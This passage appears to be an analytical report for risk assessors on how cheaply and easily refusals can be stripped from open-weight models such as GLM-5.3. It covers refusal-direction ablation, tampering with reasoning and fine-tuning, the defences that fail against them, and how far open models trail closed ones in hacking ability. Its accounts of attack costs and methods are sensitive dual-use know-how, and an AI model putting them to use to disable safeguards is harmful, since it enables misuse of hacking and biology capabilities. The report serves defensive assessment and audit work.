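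The step from 92% to 100% is only four runs out of 50, and a model that complies 50 times in a row could still refuse up to about 6% of the time. The 100% is also consistent with the 12% refusal rate on StrongREJECT, which used many different requests, while the 50 runs repeated a few set-ups. More important for an assessor, tampering with the reasoning left the weights untouched and so avoided the $4,400 cost. Someone who runs the model privately may therefore get most of the benefit of removing safeguards for almost no money, at least on this kind of task.

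Fasano and colleagues add that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. That is partly because the team could not try two of the three methods. Vonk points out that Anthropic's service does not let users write the model's reasoning or edit its weights, so the team could try only the cover story, and Claude refused.

### Conflicting accounts of the cost

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* attributes the 2,200 GPU-hours to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, while ITmedia and Vonk attribute them to GLM-5.3 itself. The Tom's Hardware article also reports that, after ablation, GLM-5.3 refused 6% of requests and Flash refused 14%. The 6% is consistent with the other accounts' figures of 3%, 2% and 12%, which average 5.7%.

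Tom's Hardware may have mixed up the two versions. It reports that GLM-5.3's weights take up 306 gigabytes in a format that normally uses one byte per parameter, which would mean the model has a little over 300 billion parameters. GLM-5.3's base model has 700 billion and would need about 700 gigabytes, so the 306-gigabyte figure may be for Flash.

But Tom's Hardware could still be right about the GPU-hours, and the other accounts may have left out a distinction that Anthropic made. In that case the cost for the full model is unknown, but it would be about $10,000 ($4,400 × 700 ÷ 306) if Flash has about 306 billion parameters and cost rises in proportion to size. Given the disagreement, an assessor can use this as a cautious figure for a first attempt.

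### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open ones as dangerous. Vonk observes that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor and that Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test the model's successors. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic is considering a stock market listing. The industry as a whole is also split by commercial interest. Wright recounts that in July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter defending open weights, which Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

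This interest is a reason to treat some of Anthropic's claims more carefully than others. The company wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. Yet the original model refused about 90% of harmful requests in Anthropic's own tests, and Vonk notes that Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks to finish its safety work. The model did have safeguards, and Anthropic found that they were easy to remove. Its figures for cost and refusals are harder to slant, because any rival could check them for a few thousand dollars. The claim that the model kept most of its ability is less firm, because Anthropic chose the tests and what counts as a small loss is a matter of interpretation.

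None of the press accounts from the days after publication mentions an independent replication. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. This makes it very likely that others can remove the safeguards, but it does not confirm Anthropic's figures for cost and refusal rates, or the quality of the stripped model. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote that users who host the previous model, GLM-5.2, themselves can get around its safeguards. This was an assumption, because NIST had tested only how well the model resisted manipulative prompts.

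### Why larger models cost more, but not much more

Changing a model's weights usefully requires running the model to see what it does. A larger model needs more arithmetic per token and more memory for its weights. At one byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters fits on a single data-centre card, but one with 700 billion has to be spread over several (Tom's Hardware assumes eight).

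Training a model is expensive because it involves processing trillions of tokens. Removing refusals takes far fewer, since it only has to undo a small and shallow change. RAND's figure of $78 million for training GPT-4 is about 18,000 times what Anthropic spent removing refusals from GLM-5.3. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but removal would still be far cheaper than training even if the ratio were 100 times too high.

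Both costs grow with model size, so a developer cannot make removal unaffordable by building a larger model. If the cost of removal rose in proportion to size, removing the safeguards from a model ten times as large as GLM-5.3 would cost about $44,000 on the first attempt. That would deter an individual, but a criminal group that had already carried out a few successful extortions could pay it.

The cost also depends on the price of renting GPUs. Anthropic's figures work out to $2 per GPU-hour, while Tom's Hardware quotes $3.79 for one H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. At the higher price, 2,200 GPU-hours would cost about $8,300. Eight GPUs would finish the work in about eleven and a half days.

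Tom's Hardware concludes that stripping the model, running it and producing a working attack would be incredibly expensive, and that this may be the biggest hurdle for a malicious user. That is fair for someone working alone, but not for a mid-tier group, since $8,300 is less than many software engineers earn in a month. Such a group will probably spend more on staff than on computers, and none of the published figures includes staff time.

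### Working out a method and repeating it

Anthropic estimates, in a footnote that Vonk reports, that a team with previous experience would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. By that estimate, nearly three quarters of the computing in Anthropic's test went into learning how to do it. Nobody has measured the 600 hours, and Anthropic has a reason to prefer a low number. But a second attempt normally costs much less than the first.

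The 2024 result suggests that even 600 GPU-hours, Anthropic's estimate for an experienced team, is far more than the edit alone requires. Volkov needed half a GPU-hour for a model with 70 billion parameters. A model ten times the size would take about 5 GPU-hours if nothing else changed, so size can't explain why Anthropic's estimate is 120 times that. Most likely, Volkov's figure covers one successful run with a method that already worked on that model, while Anthropic's also includes trying several versions on an unfamiliar model and testing each one.

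How much work an attacker has to do therefore depends heavily on what other people have already done. Researchers have developed and published the basic methods, so attackers don't have to. Adapting a method to a new and very large model seems to take hundreds or thousands of GPU-hours. After someone has done this and shared the details, repeating it may take only a few hours, and anyone who downloads a finished copy skips the work.

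Cost figures therefore go out of date quickly, and the true cost is usually lower. The $4,400 figure for removing GLM-5.3's safeguards is what one team spent on its first attempt, about a month after the weights were released, and the next team would probably spend less.

### A laboratory's skill and a criminal group's

DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, an article on a Turkish technology site, states that the Anthropic researchers had no earlier experience with ablation. Their work still doesn't show what beginners can do, because they lacked practice with only this one technique. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what AI models can do in an attacker's hands. Anthropic trains some of the world's most capable models, and the researchers can presumably ask the people who train them for help. In the tiers that Tse and colleagues use,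 they belong with the actors who have the means of an AI developer.

In the Financial Times test, journalists with little skill relied on a tool that had the expertise built in, and they used it on an older model that many people had already modified. So there is evidence that people with little skill can remove safeguards from an older, smaller model, and that highly skilled people can remove them from a very large new one. Neither test covers a few moderately skilled people working on the largest open model available, which is the case that matters most for judging a mid-tier group.

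The developers who modified GLM-5.3 within days of its launch come closer to that case. Kumari does not describe their training or resources, and some may be specialists who do this regularly. Still, their speed suggests that removing safeguards does not require a large laboratory.

A ransomware crew already has some useful skills for removing safeguards, since it rents servers under false names, installs unfamiliar software on them and fixes what breaks. It may know nothing about how language models represent refusal, but a good tool makes that knowledge unnecessary. If the crew gets stuck, it needs one competent machine-learning engineer for a few weeks. Hiring one for a criminal project risks exposure, which may deter some groups more than the cost of computing.

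### The steps that still need competence

Removing safeguards once required a researcher to work out what to change in the model. Automated tools now do this, and for models small enough to fit on one machine, little other work is left. An assessor should assume that anyone who can follow installation instructions can remove the safeguards from these models.

The largest models are harder to handle. GLM-5.3's weights come in 141 files and need data-centre hardware, according to Vonk. Whoever removes the safeguards has to make several graphics cards work together and keep a long job running, and existing tools may not yet support a new model's design. This is ordinary work for a professional engineer, but it would stop most novices. Good tools and other people's published work can save the most effort at this step, so it is likely to get easier for each model over time.

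Checking the result also takes skill, since a stripped model can have hidden faults like the one that spoiled a run of Fafuła's predictions. A laboratory checks by running the original and stripped models through the same tests. Anthropic did this, and this testing is probably one reason its bill was so high.

An attacker often doesn't need to know exactly how much ability a model lost when its safeguards were removed, such as whether it was 3% or 8%. A group that wants to break into computers can try the stripped model on a practice target, and loses an afternoon if the attack fails. In biology, a wrong instruction may be discovered only after weeks of laboratory work, or never, so a group needs a specialist to judge the model's answers, even if a tool can remove the refusals without expert help.

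Removing safeguards is a small obstacle for a mid-tier group with one capable engineer and about $10,000, even on the largest open models. The harder the model's advice is to test, the more the group depends on its own expertise. A novice is unlikely to be able to remove the safeguards from a model of that size alone, and has to find a copy that someone else has already modified.

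## Whether developers can make removal fail

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop people from changing them, but can try to make the changes less rewarding. The developer can try to train refusals that survive tampering, or to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model so that removing its refusals gains an attacker little. Leaving out the knowledge still helps after the refusals are gone, because the attacker has to supply what is missing, whereas an attacker who defeats tamper-resistant refusals gets the model's full ability at once.

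### Refusals built to survive tampering

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests in its current form. Tamper-resistant training also aims to make the model harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. In TAR, a method from 2025, the developer repeatedly takes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes it as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the next attacked copy is more likely to refuse. A separate part of the training keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they were.

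SEAM, also from 2025, lets an attacker fine-tune the model to give harmful answers, but makes that fine-tuning damage the model's ability to give useful ones. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the model's error on the chosen examples. SEAM is designed to make the direction that improves harmful answers oppose the direction that improves useful ones. Suppose a step towards harmful answers is (1, 0) and a step towards useful ones is (−0.8, 0.6), both of length 1. Their overlap is 1 × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = −0.8, so each step towards harmful answers undoes 0.8 of a step towards useful ones.

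Both methods are designed for attackers who fine-tune. Other defences target ablation, and Young collects their reported gains. One suppresses the model's refusal direction during training, so that the model learns to refuse without it. This cut the success rate of ablation attacks on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%, and a related method cut success by about 95%. Another defence spreads the refusal over more of the answer, so that it depends less on a few opening words. Ablation then reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% in ordinary models.

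Some developers try deception instead. Adding decoy directions to a model, so that an attacker deletes the wrong ones, lowered the success rate of one attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. Another defence trains the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests once an attacker has removed its refusals, which would hinder novices most.

These are large gains, but most of these defences target one way of finding the refusal direction. An attacker is free to use another.

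### Simple attacks on strong defences

Pretraining already gives models much of the knowledge an attacker wants, so the attacker may not need to add any. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* by applying TAR and SEAM to small open models and then attacking them without fine-tuning. They used ablation, wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, or did both. The success rate against the defended models rose from under 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence, the model and the test.

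The table gives their results for ablation alone on Llama 3.1 8B. The first three rows show the share of harmful requests the model answered before and after ablation, and the last row shows its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, before any attack.

| Test | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
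| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |
| MMLU score | 68.0% | 63.0% | 47.4% |

SEAM did little against ablation. TAR did better, but it lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4%, a loss few developers would accept. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions scores about 25%, so the drop removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Part of TAR's apparent resistance may simply come from making the model less capable. The TAR model also answered 29% of HarmBench's harmful requests before anyone attacked it, which makes it an exception to the "under 10%" in the headline result.

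TAR's results vary too much, even within the study, for an assessor to rely on the favourable ones. Kuo and colleagues give its HarmBench figure after ablation as 33% in one table and 77% in another that should match. When they later compared five defences on the same model, TAR's figure on BeaverTails was 83%, compared with 26% earlier.

The headline range can also overstate the attack's success, because the researchers counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 edited versions of the model answered it. With a single version chosen in advance, the figures for SEAM were 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and only 8% on HarmBench. But ten versions chosen in advance achieved, on average, 85% of the success of all 96, so the attack doesn't depend on a huge search. An automatic judge decided what counted as harmful, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

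Kuo and colleagues then trained models to resist ablation. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time. Adding TAR gave the best combination they found. It reduced fine-tuning success to 43%, but the model still answered 67% of harmful requests after ablation, which is a simple edit. All these models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the defences would work better or worse on a model a hundred times larger.

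### Safety mixed into pretraining

A developer can also mix safety material into pretraining, so that caution becomes part of how the model represents a subject. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) compared several versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Some had learned from filtered text, some also from unsafe passages rewritten as cautionary ones, and some from text with labels marking harmful content or from examples of refusals. After ablation, versions that relied on a single kind of safety signal lost many of their refusals, while the version that combined all of them lost only a few.

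This is encouraging evidence that how a model learns caution matters. But the researchers tested each version on only 50 harmful requests, so one answer changes a result by 2 percentage points. They also used one standard procedure without searching for a better one. Alibaba's Qwen3 lost no refusals under the same procedure, but later Qwen models lost most of theirs when Young tried several methods and searched for good settings. A model that keeps its refusals after one standard edit may therefore still lose them to another.

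### Newer models against their predecessors

If developers were getting better at making removal fail, newer open models should keep more of their refusals than older ones after being edited to remove them. Young's comparison, published in November 2026, covers four pairs of models with 22 to 32 billion parameters and a smaller Qwen pair. In each of the four larger pairs, the newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. An automatic judge counted refusals on 972 harmful requests that had not been used to choose the edits.

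Young used two kinds of editing methods. Direction-based methods estimate one or more refusal directions and delete them. The optimisation-based method searches for changes that make the model process harmful requests more like harmless ones, without estimating a refusal direction. Arrows in the table point from the older model to the newer one.

| Pair | Refusals before editing | Average change, direction-based | Refusals left, optimisation-based | Lowest left by any main method |
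|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.8 27B | 77% → 90% | +11 points | 6% → 40% | 4% → 14% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88% → 89% | +5 | 27% → 1% | 27% → 1% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83% → 84% | +37 | 13% → 11% | 4% → 11% |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 56% → 74% | −1 | 5% → 4% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 4B | 72% → 89% | +17 | 5% → 19% | 5% → 18% |

After direction-based editing, refusal in the newer models ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than in their predecessors. After optimisation-based editing, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. There is no general trend, and the two types of editing often give different results for the same pair of models. For the OLMo pair, the direction-based results alone would suggest that developers had made real progress, but the optimisation-based results show almost none.

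The last column matters most to an assessor, because an attacker can try every method and keep the best result. By that measure, safeguards were harder to remove from the newer model in three pairs, but none of the newer models kept a refusal rate above 18%. The best method reduced Gemma 4's refusal rate to less than 1%.

Three of the newer models also refused more before editing. In the smaller Qwen pair, for instance, the older model refused 72% of harmful requests and the newer one 89%. Some of the extra refusal left after editing may therefore reflect stricter training rather than greater resistance to removal.

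### Why these figures don't describe a determined group

Young used the same limited search for every method. Each search tried 100 variants of the edit and had to choose one that hardly changed the model's first-word predictions on harmless requests. Young calls the resulting figures an upper bound on the refusals that remain, and a group willing to search longer or accept more side effects could remove more of them.

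The budget was small compared with what an attacker could spend. On one H200 GPU, the median search took 18 minutes with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with the optimisation-based one. Tom's Hardware quotes a rental price of $3.79 an hour, so these searches would cost about $1 and $5 respectively. A group with $10,000 could afford about 2,000 of the more expensive searches on models of this size.

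More searching would help because the results depend heavily on luck. When Young repeated the searches on the smaller Qwen pair from a different random starting point, refusals changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. The newer model's apparent 14-point advantage under the optimisation-based method disappeared. Young ran each search on the main pairs only once. He considers only one of the differences, the direction-based increase in OLMo, larger than chance would produce under both ways of estimating this variation.

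Other people have already removed refusals more thoroughly than Young's searches did. A publicly available stripped version of Qwen 3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version, and one of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Their average scores on five ability tests stayed within a point of the originals' scores. So people have removed almost all refusals from the two newer models whose refusals had looked hardest to remove among the main pairs.

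### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can instead accept that people will remove a model's refusals, and limit what the model knows. Casper and colleagues explain in their review that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. The best way to keep a model from learning something is therefore to filter it out of the text before training starts.

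O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models scored much lower on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of such threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier defences added after pretraining had mostly failed within a few dozen steps.

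The filter used less than 1% as much computing as training did, but it removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues, whose co-authors include O'Brien, conclude from this and similar work that filtering can produce durable safeguards when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it targets narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxic language. This is probably because a model can relearn a tendency from a few examples and work out much of a narrow topic from neighbouring subjects, whereas a whole field contains too many facts to recover in either way.

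Filtering has also failed in at least one reported case, when OpenAI tried a version of it in its work on the open-weight gpt-oss models. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of the method matter. Outsiders can rarely check these details, because developers often don't publish how much text they removed. A developer may not discover a mistake until the end of a long training run, when fixing it means starting again. Larger models may also need stricter filters, since they can learn more from the few dangerous documents that get through.

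Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology because the knowledge needed to find and exploit a flaw overlaps with what a programmer needs to fix it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large commercial model announced in October 2026.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to The News International, Moonshot removed hacking material from mid-training, which continues pretraining on more carefully chosen text, and from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Moonshot kept general programming in both phases.

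The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's vulnerability test, compared with 90.5% for the unfiltered version. It failed twice as often, but still succeeded about nine times for every ten successes of the unfiltered model. That difference matters little to an attacker who has several possible targets or is willing to try again.

K3.1 Pro also outperformed its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November. Once they are out, an attacker who relies on open models will be better off than before. Filtering made the improvement smaller, which may be worthwhile, but it didn't reduce the hacking ability that anyone can download.

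Moonshot claims less than some headlines suggest. It says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that the company concedes the model can still find security flaws, though less well than other advanced models. No outside group has verified either score. A single test with scores near its maximum is also weak evidence about harder tasks, where filtering might have reduced the model's performance by more or less than it did on this test.

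The measures matter more because a Kimi model's refusals may offer little protection against hacking even before anyone removes them. When NIST and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Nobody then needs to remove refusals, and only the model's ability limits how much hacking it can do.

### What a group could train back in

A model trained on filtered data can still learn what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them sufficiently burdensome.

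The computing is affordable. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 300 million tokens, as in the Deep Ignorance test, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A data-centre GPU running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under nine hours, for less than $35 at the rental prices already quoted. For a model with 700 billion parameters, the same training would take about 870 GPU-hours and cost between $1,700 and $3,300. Models that use only some of their weights for each token would cost less to train.

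These sums cover only the cost of the attack that the filtered models withstood. A successful attack might need ten times as much text, or a different kind of training. Even then, a well-funded criminal group could afford the computing, so the protection has to come from the difficulty of getting the data.

Three hundred million tokens is about 225 million words, or roughly 2,500 books. A group has to find this much relevant text and judge its quality, which takes people who know the field. A mid-tier group with a specialist could begin this work, but a novice wouldn't know what was missing. If one group published a copy, others wouldn't have to repeat the work, as with stripped models.

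Hacking skill is probably easier to restore than biological skill. Programs can generate hacking practice tasks and check automatically whether an attack worked, so a group can produce much of the training data itself. Biology has no comparable automatic check. *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's security laboratory built a specialised cybersecurity model this way, using synthetic data and several stages of further training. This shows that a team can add such skill after pretraining, but the laboratory is part of one of China's largest technology companies, not a mid-tier group, and it did not start from a deliberately filtered model.

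A group may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information they had not learned in training when it appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool. Filtering therefore removes the model as a source of knowledge, which novices need most, but a specialist who already has the right documents can still get much of the model's help in using them.

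### Attacking a model before releasing it

Since neither strategy gives a guarantee, it is more useful for a developer to estimate before release how dangerous the model would be if someone tried to make it as harmful as possible. OpenAI tried to estimate this for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The team trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, then compared the result with other open and closed models.

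The specially trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models, but OpenAI judged that it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Unlike a refusal rate, such a test also covers a group that trains in knowledge the developer left out. But under OpenAI's approach, the developer chooses how much effort to put into the test and has a commercial interest in a reassuring result. A better training method or dataset can also appear a year later, when the weights are already out. And because the model is compared with other open models, each new release can pass by adding only slightly to what is already available, while the ability that anyone can download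 keeps rising. An assessor should therefore also ask for results on a fixed scale, such as the tasks an apprentice or an expert could complete.

### Evidence to require

A developer's claim that an open model resists safeguard removal is false if anyone's attack succeeds. Testing only a few attacks can therefore mislead, as Gemma 4 shows. It refused 89.3% of harmful requests before editing and 90.1% after one of Young's direction-based edits, but only 0.6% after the optimisation-based edit.

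Young proposes a minimum audit, and the other studies suggest some additions. An assessor should ask for the following.

1. Attacks of several kinds, including at least one direction-based and one optimisation-based edit, and fine-tuning, which Young's audit leaves out. At least one should be a method that the defence wasn't designed to stop.
2. A stated budget in money and GPU-hours that matches the attacker in question, with two or more runs per method and results at more than one level of permitted damage to the model.
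3. Harmful requests from more than one source. Direction-based editing left 49 points more refusal in Gemma 4 than in Gemma 2 on a set of malicious programming requests, but 7 points less on the public sets.
4. At least two automatic judges, plus people to check a sample. Young suggests that people label 100 answers on which the judges disagree, which would estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 6 points, and 50 on which they agree.
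5. Ability scores for the model with and without the defence, and again after the attack. TAR's fall on MMLU is the kind of cost that a refusal rate conceals.
6. A search for stripped copies that other people have already published, and a test of the best one.

If the developer relies on filtering its training data, the assessor needs to measure the model's ability rather than its refusal rate. After a serious attempt to train the missing ability back in, the assessor should compare the filtered model's scores with those of an otherwise identical unfiltered model, on tasks hard enough to reveal any difference. The assessor should also test the filtered model with search tools and relevant documents, because a skilled group would use it that way.

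## How far open models trail closed ones

An attacker who is refused by a closed model and switches to an open one can get only as much help as the best open model can give at the time. For hacking, the best open model has been GLM-5.3 since Z.ai published its weights in late August 2026. The further it falls short of the closed model, the more help the attacker loses by switching. Researchers usually express this gap in months.

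### Computing a lag

The simplest measure of the lag is how long before an open model's release a closed model first matched or beat its score on a test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this measure to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several general tests. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, scored 51 on its release on 16 June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level. But the best closed model in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag can be short even when the difference in ability is large, if closed models have just improved quickly.

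Benchmark scores contain error, so measuring the gap also requires deciding what counts as catching up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single figure called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that since January, open models had trailed closed ones by four months on average. For each day in that period, it compared the best open model so far with earlier closed models and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for error, Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

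That rule is generous to open models. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. The margins of error on both scores span about ten points, so Kimi may count as level with Gemini under the generous rule, though it is still behind under the strict one.

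The lag can also be estimated from the gap in index points. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closed models take about 7 months to gain 8 points, or 6 to 9 months across the confidence interval. The same index can therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months. The four-month figure is the time after which an open model is plausibly as good as a closed one, which is sooner than the time after which it is clearly as good.

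### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking

In July 2026, UK AISI published the most detailed study of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. On its 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months before. The result held at all four difficulty levels. It also held when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 20 times as many tokens per task, so the match does not depend on a tight token budget.

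The Institute's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", is a harder test. It has about 20 machines on four subnets, and an attack takes 32 steps in sequence, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which had matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that came out seven months earlier and was not among the best at hacking even then.

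UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Which lag an assessor should use depends on the attacker. A mid-tier group can plan the attack itself and give the model one problem at a time, so the lag on short tasks is probably more relevant. A novice needs the model to plan and carry out the whole attack, so the longer lag should apply.

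Together, these results put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months the Institute measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Open models seem to have caught up somewhat in hacking, but not in general.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2 with different tests. It compared the model's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6 and its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results using a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A 400-point increase on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task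 by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points stronger should solve it 76% of the time, and a model 400 points stronger 91%.

This method can place models on one scale even when they took different tests. But it gives each model a single level of ability for a whole field, as if a model that is better at one kind of hacking were better at every kind. GLM-5.2's results on short tasks and on the simulated network suggest that this is only roughly true.

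The table shows how much the lag varies for the same two open models. Any date given for a closed model comes from Epoch's list of releases.

| Open model | Test | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | General index used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined hacking score | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 4.3 months |
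| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | 6.1 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, overall ability | – | About 8 months |

The last figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

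### Why the benchmark changes the answer

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and three closed models already out by then show large gaps on some tests and none on others. All figures are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
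| PortBench (programming, private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public test) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics test is too easy to separate these models. All four solve nearly all of it, so GLM-5.2 appears to have no lag. GPQA has almost the same problem.

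The programming problems in SWE-Bench Verified are public, so a developer can train a model towards them, deliberately or not. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has not published it. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

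*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the same pattern more widely and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the score. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

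Test results also depend on how many tokens a model may use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured how long a human expert would need for hacking tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5-hour tasks with 10 million. Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones, which is also how long it found this task length had taken to double since 2024. By these figures, the best open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

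Using five times the tokens lengthened the tasks models could complete by a factor of 3.4, equal to about ten months of progress at that pace. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, a patient attacker could more than make up the lag on tasks of this kind. They may not always gain as much, since GLM-5.2 stalled on the simulated network with plenty of its budget left.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together before then. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places its cyber capabilities above those of GLM-5.2 but significantly below those of the leading closed models.

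| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Simulated network, full completions | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| ExploitBench, share of milestones reached | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, tasks ending in full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

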